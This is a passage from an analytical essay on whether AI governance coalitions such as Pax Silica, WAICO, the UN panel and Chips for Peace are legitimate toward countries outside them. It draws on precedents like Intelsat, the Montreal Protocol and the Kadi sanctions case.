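The more inclusive bodies make no rules, whereas American export law already applies to data centres in Malaysia. Because they don't rule anyone, they need no right to rule and can easily look more legitimate than the coalition. It is harder to judge how they would compare if they had some power.

### The UN's panel and Dialogue

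The General Assembly created both UN bodies in August 2025 without a vote. The panel's experts serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, while governments discuss AI rules at the yearly Dialogue. Neither body deals with military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the experts by 117 votes to two, with American allies in Europe and Asia voting in favour alongside China and Russia. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Paraguay joined Pax Silica four months after the vote.

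No coalition can match the UN panel on consent and input, since every state had a vote on who would sit on it. The UN's work has produced few results so far. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel published preliminary findings at the July Dialogue, with evidence of human rights violations, harm to children and women, and damage to democratic institutions. The Secretary-General also announced a Global Fund for AI and a network for training people in poorer countries. Hickok and colleagues see the UN as a leading force in AI governance, but their organisation had proposed such a panel in 2023, so they are sympathetic to it.

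Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, is more pessimistic, though he was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI. He writes that when governments discussed new institutions in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

Supporters of the coalition could argue that a strong UN body does not count against them because it is not feasible, but the United States is badly placed to make this argument because it helps to make such a body infeasible. Having voted against a UN panel, it is in a weak position to cite the panel's weakness as proof that only an American-led group will work, although it can fairly say that other governments did not offer much money either. An official in Nairobi who has to decide now whether to respect the coalition's rules has no stronger UN body to turn to, so whose fault that is hardly matters to the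 decision, except when it is the United States asking for that respect.

Unlike the coalition, the panel can already give governments that distrust Washington a reason to believe its findings, for example if it found that a particular kind of model made pathogens easier to engineer.

### Is WAICO fairer than Pax Silica?

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. They included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Russia, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Ishaq Dar signed for Pakistan, two months before he warned the Security Council against gatekeeping. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African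 countries. BRICS Africa Channel reported that South Africa was one of the ten. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed at the end of July, according to CCTV.

WAICO does somewhat better than Pax Silica on consent. Countries join WAICO through a treaty they can decline to ratify, whereas Pax Silica rests on a declaration that ministers or officials sign. Beijing has invited every country to join, and no WAICO rule applies to countries that stay out. Most importantly, the signatories include Brazil and South Africa, two of the democracies whose absence is most awkward for a coalition that claims to speak for democracy.

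The signatures of Belarus, Iran and Laos count for less, as do those of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in Pax Silica. WAICO has many such members, but it covers more people than Pax Silica. The 20 members named here have about a third of the world's population by the UN's 2025 estimates, half of it in China. Without China, the figure is about 17%, compared with 12% for Pax Silica without India.

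Judging Pax Silica by American export controls and WAICO only by its charter would be unfair, because the United States set its chip rules, and China its rare earth rule, outside these bodies. If both countries' national rules count, China looks better at present mainly because it has suspended its own.

Input is harder to judge because the ministry's account of the agreement gives WAICO's aims and its seat in Shanghai, but does not explain how members will vote, what they will pay or who will choose the director. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and was the first to ratify the agreement, on 6 November, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, the closest precedent, China kept enough votes to block the most important decisions. A Tanzanian minister would need to see the voting rules before concluding that WAICO gives small members more influence than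 an American-led group would. Pax Silica has no treaty that could contain such rules.

Neither has delivered much to outsiders. According to Xinhua, a Chinese spokesperson said that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for the Global South, but members were still setting it up in November. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts China's offer of cheap or free models with the G7's talks, on the same day in June, about which "trusted partners" should have access to American models. A Nigerian clinic would find the Chinese offer more useful, but free models do not protect its patients from a model that someone has stripped of its safeguards, and WAICO has announced no tests for dangerous models.

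WAICO is therefore easier to join, but there is no evidence yet that it treats its members more fairly. Some governments see no need to choose between the two groups. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and Indonesia signed a trade agreement with Washington in February and the WAICO treaty in July.

### Two calls for testing

Neither the United States nor China joined the Finnish-Norwegian call for testing and independent evaluation in September 2026. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) asked whether global rules could be effective without the two countries.

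Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the resulting Paris Call, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and six other companies. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards. Macron also announced commitments to share warnings about serious incidents.

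The companies that signed the Paris Call promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the signatories set no common limit on the risk a model may pose. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

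The company signatures matter. Chesterman argues that private firms make many of the most important decisions: what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. In the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments committed themselves to keeping their laws consistent with human rights but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect those rights. In Paris, some of the companies made their own promises. If OpenAI keeps its promise to let outsiders test a model, people in Nigeria benefit as much as people in France, and Nigeria's government gives up nothing in return.

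Their governments also had no part in writing the promise. No country from sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America or Asia east of the Gulf signed, and companies outnumbered states ten to six. That does little harm while the commitments are voluntary and apply only to the signatories. It would do more harm if the technical standards became mandatory for every developer, because companies would then have helped write the rules for their future competitors.

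### If Washington and Beijing made a deal

The narrowest arrangement, an agreement between only the United States and China, is potentially the most powerful. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025 and China had about 15%. If the two governments agreed on a limit, few companies could train a large model outside it.

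After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping announced two modest steps, a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Other countries lose nothing by this and gain a little safety, but the channel gives them no warning of incidents. They would gain more if someone had to warn them. After the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a treaty that requires a state to notify any country that a nuclear accident on its territory might affect.

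A larger deal could be better or worse for third countries than competing blocs, depending on what it covered. A joint limit on dangerous models would directly address the race Amodei fears, because it would bind both main competitors. A deal to divide markets, or to decide who else may have advanced chips, would stop third countries from playing one supplier off against the other.

In the earlier example, a coalition that shared access left the outsider with an expected loss of 7: 4 from a possible catastrophe and 3 from restricted access. If a US-China deal cut the chance of catastrophe to 2%, the expected loss from catastrophe would fall to 2, and the outsider would do better under the deal as long as its losses from the two powers' joint control of supply stayed below 5. Compared with a coalition that denied it access, which left it with a total loss of 12, it would do better as long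 as those losses stayed below 10. A country like Malawi, which buys few chips and has weak hospitals, would probably welcome the deal. Malaysia, which earns money from customers on both sides, has more reason to worry.

A few powers can also settle a draft among themselves and then bring it to everyone else, with mixed results. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the states without nuclear weapons won changes before they signed. At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the final terms of an accord in a side meeting. Bolivia, Cuba, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela were among those that objected to the process, and the conference only "took note" of the accord. A year later in Cancún, the same conference adopted much of the accord's content through its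 normal procedure, with only Bolivia objecting. Most of the earlier objectors evidently could accept the terms once they had a part in adopting them.

Third countries have leverage over such a draft only if the two powers need their agreement. The two powers would not need it for rules on chips. They probably would for rules on dangerous models, because the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling, so developers almost anywhere could eventually build a banned one.

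### Middle powers on their own

Countries outside the two leading powers could also build frontier AI themselves. Abecassis and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, propose that "AI bridge powers" do this together, much as European countries built Airbus. Bridge powers have talent, data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. If they rely on American or Chinese models, a foreign government can cut off their access, but they fall behind if they go without.

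Under the plan, members would pool their computing power, run a few central laboratories and share the models through licences. They would oversee appointed managers, who would make most decisions quickly without waiting for consensus. The plan leaves the founders to decide whether to divide rights equally or in proportion to contributions, a choice that caused much trouble at Bretton Woods.

The money looks manageable. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the largest computing cluster about $21 billion, and it counts more than €20 billion in existing EU commitments. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, though many of them have careers in America and might not leave. Chips are a bigger obstacle. By the blueprint's figures, the G7 countries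 other than the United States had a combined stock of advanced AI chips about 7% the size of America's in October 2025. The plan also assumes, in a footnote, continued access to hardware sold largely by American companies, so Washington could stop the project by withholding licences.

Such a project would make models rather than rules, so it would not need a right to rule outsiders. It would help them by adding another supplier. The blueprint argues that a group whose members have different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold a technology from everyone else, but rich countries' record with Covid-19 vaccines suggests that this offers little reassurance. The blueprint also promises members an advantage over non-members, so for Malawi the project would be another group that leaves it out. And it would add a competitor to the race, which, in the model by Armstrong,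 Bostrom and Shulman, can increase the danger.

Regional agreements are a less ambitious option, and they give small countries more say. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) works by consensus, so Laos can block a decision as easily as Indonesia can. Its 2024 guide to AI governance is voluntary, but its planned Digital Economy Framework Agreement would set binding rules on digital trade and provide for cooperation on AI. Ministers reported substantial progress on that agreement in October 2025. ASEAN's members have already initiated one trade agreement that crosses the geopolitical divide, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which includes China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand.

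ASEAN cannot test frontier models or make the best chips, but it could bargain as a group, as Christiano recommends to weak states, over terms such as Washington's demand that data centres turn away Chinese customers. So far its members have acted separately. The Philippines and Singapore are in Pax Silica, and Brunei, Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam are in WAICO. Malaysia and Cambodia made their own deals with Washington.

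### Do broad bodies have to be weak?

Narrow membership does not by itself give a body power, although a common view holds that broad bodies gain legitimacy at the expense of power and narrow ones do the reverse. The Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration are both narrow, and neither is binding. Washington's power over chips comes from its own law and its companies' market position, and it had that power before it had a coalition.

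Broad bodies are often weak, but breadth itself may not be the reason. Chesterman describes the long UN talks on autonomous weapons, where governments tended to become less willing to accept even non-binding commitments as they became more able to deploy the weapons. A broad body is weak when its strongest members want it to be, but it can act when they want results. In 2004 the Security Council ordered every UN member to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists. India, among others, complained that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for countries that had no part in the decision. The rule was powerful, but its legitimacy was open to question even though it came from the UN.

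Aviation shows that the body that writes a rule need not be the one that enforces it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which has 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration enforces them by checking whether other countries' regulators comply and stopping a failing country's airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico was under that restriction for more than two years from 2021. Its government could dispute the American assessment of its inspectors, but it could not say that the United States had invented the standard. American power made a broadly agreed rule effective. Amodei uses aviation as his model for testing AI domestically, but the international system is at least as relevant to countries outside the coalition. However, that system took shape after 1944, when governments already knew a good deal about why aircraft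 crash, and they know much less about why AI models fail.

### Starting small because time is short

The best argument for a narrow start is that a broad agreement might come too late. Chesterman invokes a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to steer, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is hard to change. Supporters of a coalition would rather act early and risk some mistakes. They want a few like-minded governments to agree on a test in months and others to join later. Abecassis and colleagues similarly argue that middle powers must act before "a critical window of opportunity" closes.

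However, the Collingridge dilemma, when used to justify starting without Brazil, also gives Brazil a reason not to wait. If a technology is easy to shape early and hard to change later, so are the rules that govern it. Laboratories will hire staff, buy tools and design models to pass the coalition's tests. By the time Brazil joins and asks for a different test, changing it will be costly for everyone who has already complied.

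The record so far doesn't show that small groups are faster at the urgent work. Pax Silica began in December 2025 and a year later had no safety test. The UN panel went from a resolution to preliminary findings in eleven months. Broad bodies can also move quickly after a shock, as governments did when they adopted the nuclear notification treaty five months after Chernobyl, but that treaty required only that countries warn others of an accident. Chesterman thinks major changes in global institutions generally need a crisis, which is a good reason for a small group to act before one if it can.

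Some agreements that started with few members have turned out well. In 1987 two dozen governments and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They banned trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, a harsher measure than much of what Amodei proposes. But they also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 they created a fund to pay for the switch to safer chemicals, which poor and rich countries would control equally. China and India, which had refused to join on the original terms, then joined, and every UN member now belongs.

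The founders of the Montreal Protocol changed their terms because they needed the countries that had refused to join. Hundreds of millions of new refrigerators in China and India could have undone the effort to protect the ozone layer. At the International Monetary Fund, the founders could manage without the countries that wanted more votes, and for decades the voting shares stayed roughly where the founders had set them. An AI coalition would need outsiders' cooperation on dangerous models, which might come from anywhere, but could manage without it on chips, which come from a handful of countries. Outsiders therefore have more reason to accept a coalition that starts with few members for model testing than for the chip trade, where nothing would force the founders to reopen the terms.

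## Which commitments would outsiders have reason to accept?

A coalition that controlled the chip supply could treat outsiders well without needing much from them. It might sell to most of them, keep prices low and rarely interfere. Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy, explains why outsiders would still have reason to want promises that the coalition could not withdraw at will.

### Kind masters

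Philip Pettit, a philosopher who helped revive republicanism, starts from the Roman contrast between slaves and citizens. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he writes that slaves were unfree "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them", because the master could always change his mind. A citizen was free because the law protected his most important choices, as Pettit explains in the Groupe d'études géopolitiques interview *What Is Republicanism?* (2024). Domination, in this sense, means living under someone's power to interfere in your choices when you have no control over how they use it.

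Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, extends the idea to states. One state can interfere with another by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or lying about it. His examples include economic sanctions and threats to keep a country out of important international agreements, and the coalition would be able to use both. Pettit thinks dominating a state is bad for the people it represents, rather than bad in itself. If Washington can dictate Malaysia's policy on data centres, Malaysians no longer control their own government. Limits that a country accepts by treaty are different, since its people can endorse them. In *What is a Free State?*, Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni similarly argue that globalisation creates unchecked power, which wrongs states by undermining their freedom.

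Pettit argues that domination comes in degrees, and that laws and alliances can deter interference. He is answering the objection that a strong country can always hurt a weak one, so every weak country is dominated and the word explains nothing. His rough measure is whether countries' representatives can talk frankly to one another, with nobody forced into "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". If a Malaysian minister kept quiet about an American chip rule because Malaysian companies had licence applications pending, the relationship would fail that test, even if Washington then approved every application.

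The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks people's real objection is to being someone's inferior, rather than to being exposed to their power, as Pettit holds. Outsiders could object to both. Promises that bind the coalition would address their exposure to its power, while votes and limits that apply equally to members and outsiders would do more to address their inferior status.

Republicanism limits what outsiders can claim. For Pettit, a country can claim freedom only in choices that every country could make at the same time. It has no claim to do things that spread harm, such as helping to breed bacteria that resist antibiotics. Brazil could therefore accept, without being dominated, a ban on releasing a model that helps people engineer pathogens, provided that Brazil had a part in controlling the order that imposed the ban.

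### Limiting the rules to catastrophes

A coalition could promise to bind outsiders only on AI that might cause a catastrophe in other countries. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) includes a similar limit in its plan for an American-led agreement. Developers would test frontier models for specific dangerous abilities before release. The agreement would not apply to models without those abilities, so each government could regulate them as it liked. Indonesia, for example, would make its own rules for a translation model, but common rules would cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

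Such a limit helps meet the output standard by confining the coalition to the problems where a common rule helps most. It also helps with consent, because a government can better understand what it is agreeing to when the power is narrow. But someone has to enforce the limit, since American officials could describe any large data centre as a potential catastrophe. The promise would mean little unless the coalition had to show what the danger was.

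Amodei already proposes a similar limit for Americans. The government could block a model only over one of his four risks, with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He does not apply the same limit to the coalition's power to deny chips.

Amodei's demand that members reject AI-powered repression is harder to justify to outsiders, because a government that spies on its own citizens may harm nobody abroad. The demand has some support in Pettit's theory, under which states have no right to oppress their own people. But if one foreign government enforces that principle at its own discretion, those people may end up dominated by both governments. The coalition could still refuse to sell surveillance tools to an abusive police force, since refusing does not require a right to rule.

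Outsiders also have reason to insist that the same limits apply to the coalition's own models. Amodei's tests would cover American companies, but he also wants members to build up classified compute and does not say whether governments' secret models would be tested. O'Keefe warns that states may find it harder to regulate their own AI projects than private ones, and may regulate their national champions leniently. A loss of control in a secret American laboratory could harm Ghana as much as one in a Chinese laboratory. Members could not publish tests of military systems, but they could let a few security-cleared inspectors from several countries confirm that the tests took place. Equal limits would probably improve the rules too, since officials have reason to make a test workable if their own companies must pass it.

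### What Chips for Peace offers

O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, named the Chips for Peace proposal after Atoms for Peace. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and use export controls and other tools to prevent non-members from having high-risk models. The shared benefits would compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and the controls would stop outsiders from undercutting the countries that comply.

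Under O'Keefe's proposal, governments would negotiate common safety standards and put them into their own laws. Experts from a central organisation would inspect member countries, which would also assess one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models. O'Keefe expects allies to want procedures that "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", but he does not design them or say who would hear an expelled country's defence.

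Benefits alone cannot legitimise the plan, though O'Keefe presents benefit-sharing partly as a way to do so. His better idea is to put likely recipients "in the driver's seat" in deciding which benefits they want, and to have them help shape the whole agreement from the start. Giving them these roles would serve the input standard.

O'Keefe also identifies a serious risk that a country might take shared chips or model weights, the files that make up a trained model, and then break the agreement. The coalition therefore has reason to offer things it can take back, while the recipient has reason to want things it can keep. The table compares O'Keefe's five suggestions on both points and adds a sixth from *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, which proposes that people and institutions around the world own shares in the companies building the most capable AI.

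| Benefit | Can the supplier withdraw it? | What a country that broke the agreement would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap use of models hosted abroad | Yes, at once | Nothing |
| Reserved computing capacity for running models | Yes, if the machines are abroad | Nothing, if the machines are abroad |
| Help adapting models to local needs | Only future help | The adapted models, if it holds the files |
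| Help building up local expertise | Only future help | The skills |
| Cash | Only future payments | The money already paid |
| Shares in AI companies | Only by seizing or freezing them | The shares |

Cash and shares look best on this comparison, since they are hard to take back and cannot be used to build a pathogen. Neither replaces access to AI, because a Nigerian clinic with money still needs someone willing to sell it a model. Shares also tend to go to those who can afford them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund could buy a large stake, but Malawi would need the coalition to give it one. The shareholding proposal includes protections against expropriation, but Western governments' freezing of Russia's reserves in 2022 shows how quickly a country can lose access to its foreign assets in a conflict.

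The best compromise on access to models may be to limit the coalition's power to suspend it. The coalition could suspend a model immediately, but only for dangers listed in the agreement and for at most 30 days. Access would then resume unless an independent panel confirmed the danger. Washington's 18-day order in June 2026 would have fitted within the 30-day limit, but officials would have had to name the danger and could not have extended the order beyond 30 days on their own.

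A notice period would also strengthen the right to leave. In the earlier example, a member that depended on the coalition's models would fall to 2 if it left, so the coalition could worsen its terms until membership was worth barely more than 2. Suppose the coalition had to keep supplying a departing member for two years, long enough for the member to find other suppliers and end up at 4. The coalition would then have to keep membership worth at least 4.

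### Who applies the entry test

Amodei would admit countries that meet the coalition's standards, but if the United States judged each application, it would interpret those standards to suit its interests at the time. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exception for India shows how easily governments can waive such rules for a friendly country.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that an international agency certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and that countries without a certificate be unable to import advanced chips. The United States could then no longer keep a country out just because it disliked that country's foreign policy. This serves the consent standard, since governments would know what they were agreeing to and could rely on the agency's decisions.

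However, certified countries would need a right to buy chips. Otherwise, the rule that uncertified countries may not buy them would be only another restriction. Poor countries would also need help to qualify, or an exemption for small purchases, because Malawi may not be able to afford a regulator for models that nobody there is building.

A membership test limited to safety practices would fall between two kinds of institution. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) distinguishes institutions that require members to share values from those, like China's, that ask for no common political model. The first kind is more cohesive, while the second can grow larger but may agree on less. Vietnam could pass a safety test by checking its developers and reporting accidents, without becoming a democracy. The coalition Amodei proposes would lose some of its influence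 over repression, but its inspectors could reach more of the places where dangerous models might appear.

### How the United States gave up control of Intelsat

Outsiders would have a stronger position if they could vote on the rules that affect them. A rule on foreign data centres might need a majority of the countries that host them as well as a majority of members. That would help meet the input standard without giving those countries a vote on mutual defence. It would be difficult to persuade the leader to accept this, but the United States has accepted something similar before.

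In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and wanted a global network before the Soviet Union could build one. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes what followed. The US government created a private company, Comsat, and in 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries founded Intelsat to own the satellites. The US government kept the UN and developing countries out of the talks because it feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that developing countries would demand one vote per country.

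Members' votes were based on their expected use of the system, which officials estimated from telephone traffic. Credit for domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres increased the United States' share. It began with about 60% of the votes but could not decide everything alone. The treaty, which Britain published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required choices such as the type of satellite and the main budgets to have support worth at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's own vote. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so if they sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it for good.

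The other countries accepted American control partly because the treaty made it provisional. Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, in a report reflecting "all shades of opinion", and the United States then had to call a conference. Any permanent agreement had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, and had to let all its parties contribute to general policy.

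| Date | American share of votes | What set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | About 60% | Estimated use |
| 1964 to 1973 | Never below 50.5% | New members could hold at most 17% between them |
| From 1973 | At most 40% | A cap in the permanent agreement |
| 1996 | About 19% | Comsat's investment share, based on use |
| 2001 | None | Intelsat became a private company |

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) contains the permanent rules. Suppose that the United States accounted for half of all use and the board had 20 governors. The American governor could cast only 40% of the votes, and the other 19 would split the remaining ten percentage points equally, gaining about half a point each. An important decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever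 their share of the votes. With 40%, the United States could block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second.

The agreement also helped small countries. Each government had one vote in an assembly that considered general policy. Five or more small members from the same region could share a governor however little they had invested, though the number of such seats was limited. Everyone, including users outside the organisation, paid the same rate for the same type of service, and outside users could also submit complaints. By contrast, the United States still has its veto at the IMF.

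The United States had largely self-interested reasons for this. It wanted speed and early control, expected its technical lead to shrink, and tried to make the provisional phase last as long as it could. It also needed other countries to permit ground stations and to agree on radio frequencies in a body where each country had one vote. The developing countries that joined later still had to accept a system that others designed.

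The division of control inside Intelsat did not limit what the United States did outside it. *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes how Washington decided in 1984 to allow American competitors. By the mid-1990s, GAO put Comsat's share of Intelsat at 19%, still the largest. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) explains a bill intended to make Intelsat a private company. The committee accepted that the United States could "influence, but not control" the organisation, so the bill would have kept Intelsat from selling directly to American customers until it privatised, and required the United States to leave if the privatisation fell short. Congress passed a version in 2000, and Intelsat was privatised in 2001.

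Developing countries had something to lose from that change, because Intelsat's equal prices meant that when competition pushed down rates in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. Likewise, votes on an AI coalition's joint board would do little for Malaysia if the United States could still change its own export law at any time, so any promise would have to cover that law as well.

### Rules that run out

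Intelsat's early treaty required the founders to renegotiate, but it stayed in force until a new agreement replaced it, so the United States would have kept its majority if the talks had failed. An outsider would do better with rules that lapse after, say, five years unless both the members and the affected countries renew them. The founders would then need an agreement more than the outsiders did. States without nuclear weapons gave up this kind of leverage when they made the NPT permanent in 1995.

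Expiry serves the consent standard, because governments would have to agree again after seeing how the rules worked, but it could be dangerous for safety rules. If tests for pathogen-making models had to be renewed every five years, a country could threaten to block renewal unless it got cheaper chips. It seems better to let the chip controls and trade preferences expire, while the safety tests continue until the parties agree on a replacement. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a newer proposal that draws heavily on Intelsat, also aims to avoid locking in major decisions. It would give a single international project a monopoly on building AI as capable as people in all areas, so a mistake in the project's founding rules could be very hard to undo.

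### Reasons, hearings and appeal

The best precedent for hearings comes from the UN Security Council's list of people it linked to al-Qaida. Governments had to freeze the assets of everyone on the list. A committee of Council members chose the names, often using secret evidence. In October 2001 it added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets.

Kadi sued in the EU's courts. In 2008 the Court of Justice struck down the EU's measure as it applied to him, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a chance to answer it. The court held that EU law had to respect basic rights even when it carried out the Security Council's decisions, though it claimed no power over the Council itself. The ruling was a serious problem for the Council because it depended on governments to enforce its list.

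In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who considers petitions from people on the al-Qaida list. The official gathers information from governments, talks to the petitioner and reports to the committee. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep the name or a member refers the case to the Council. One hostile government can no longer keep a person on the list by itself. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012 after he petitioned.

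The office covers only one of the UN's sanctions lists, and governments can refuse to share their secret evidence. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge who held the post from 2018, resigned in 2021 and complained that the office lacked institutional independence.

Even so, it offers more than the US government gives a foreign company on its trade blacklist. The company can ask to be removed, but officials from the agencies that manage the list decide, and the export regulations allow no appeal. A coalition could appoint a reviewer with security clearance to see the secret evidence and give the company a summary. If the reviewer found the case weak, the restriction would end after 60 days unless nearly all members voted to keep it.

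Amodei thinks anyone facing adverse action by the US government should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. He also wants the coalition to apply his domestic ideas internationally. If it extended this one to outsiders, a Malaysian data-centre operator could contest a restriction using a model as good as the officials' own. Otherwise, officials could use a model against the operator that they had barred it from using.

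A hearing improves throughput legitimacy, the quality of the decision-making process, but gives outsiders no vote on the rules. It still limits arbitrary power, which is Pettit's concern. The Kadi case suggests how outsiders might get a hearing. Like the UN Security Council, the coalition will need foreign help to enforce its restrictions. If courts in Brazil or India refused to enforce a blacklist that gave those listed no chance to defend themselves, the coalition's members would have a practical reason to appoint a reviewer.

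### Four designs

Most proposals for combining these commitments resemble one of four designs. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control", which would keep the most advanced AI within a small group of American allies. Amodei proposes an open club that others could join later. Chips for Peace proposes an NPT-style exchange, in which countries would receive technology and other benefits for accepting limits. Ryan would give the power to restrict models to a body with a wider mandate.

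| Design | Consent | Input | Output for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed club | None, and outsiders cannot join | None | Some protection from dangerous models, but little access |
| Amodei's open club | Real for those who could comfortably refuse | Little, since founders write the standards first | Good for those admitted; uncertain for the rest |
| NPT-style exchange | By treaty, though refusal may mean losing chips | Some, if recipients help write it | Potentially good, if the benefits are enforceable |
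| Mandate from a wider body | Broadest, if most states ratify it | Strongest | Could be best, but slow and easy for a major power to block |

Although the closed club is the weakest on paper, it asks less of outsiders than the open club, because a group that wants no new members has no reason to judge how other countries govern themselves. Its main danger is that outsiders have no say over what it does to them. The AI Diffusion Rule came close to this design. The Carnegie Endowment explains that the rule would have divided the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes, and a large middle group facing limits. One American administration wrote the rule and the next abandoned it, so the countries in the middle could not rely on their quotas or appeal against them.

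The open club improves on this by offering outsiders a way to join. But *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that clubs of aligned countries may find it harder to enlist others later, even though they make decisions easier. The exchange does better at enlisting others if future recipients help write it, but it is hard to enforce, as the NPT's promise of disarmament shows.

Ryan's plan has four steps. Before the next big advance in capability, the UN General Assembly would begin a process on how to verify what frontier developers are doing. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. Negotiators would use the experience of arms control to design checks that rivals could accept. Finally, a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition would work with the UN, regional organisations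 and independent assessors to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

This would give Malawi a part in writing the standards, whereas the other designs mainly concern what it should receive. But Ryan does not explain how the final body would get its power. General Assembly resolutions do not generally bind states, a treaty would bind only those that ratified it, and the United States and China can each veto a binding decision by the Security Council. His first three steps are much easier, and a coalition could join them without waiting for the fourth. It could, for instance, promise to replace its own tests with the common standards once they exist.

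### What the leader would give up

Supporters of the coalition can reply that some of these commitments would give up the lead that everything else depends on. If outsiders could vote on chip exports, they might vote to sell chips to China. If the coalition guaranteed everyone a large supply of chips, rivals could rent or smuggle them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends building data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop even these partners from overtaking America in compute.

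The reply is a strong objection to an unconditional right to chips but a much weaker one to the other commitments. Publishing entry criteria, giving reasons and hearing appeals would take up some officials' time and embarrass them, but would not help China train a model. Testing the coalition's own models would use up part of the lead, but Amodei already proposes such tests and evidently thinks the delay is worth it.

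Outsiders have a strong claim to vote on what their own data centres must do, but a weak one to vote on whether American companies may sell chips to China. A host country such as Malaysia could use its vote to protect a profitable trade with Chinese customers, and the coalition would then have to persuade or pay it. This would be slower and more expensive for members than issuing an order, but any government that respected Malaysia's right to make its own laws would have to accept that.

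How much the founders would concede also depends on whether they expect their lead to grow or shrink. The United States accepted a smaller role in Intelsat partly because it expected its advantage to shrink anyway, which fits Ikenberry's argument that a leader gains by binding itself early. Forethought points out that if American dominance in AI were likely to grow, Washington would have less reason to trade future control for early influence. Outsiders that expect the lead to grow should therefore press for binding terms now. O'Keefe gives the founders a reason to hurry too. If China built its own supply of advanced chips, Chips for Peace would be much weaker unless China joined, and by then the founders would have less to offer it.

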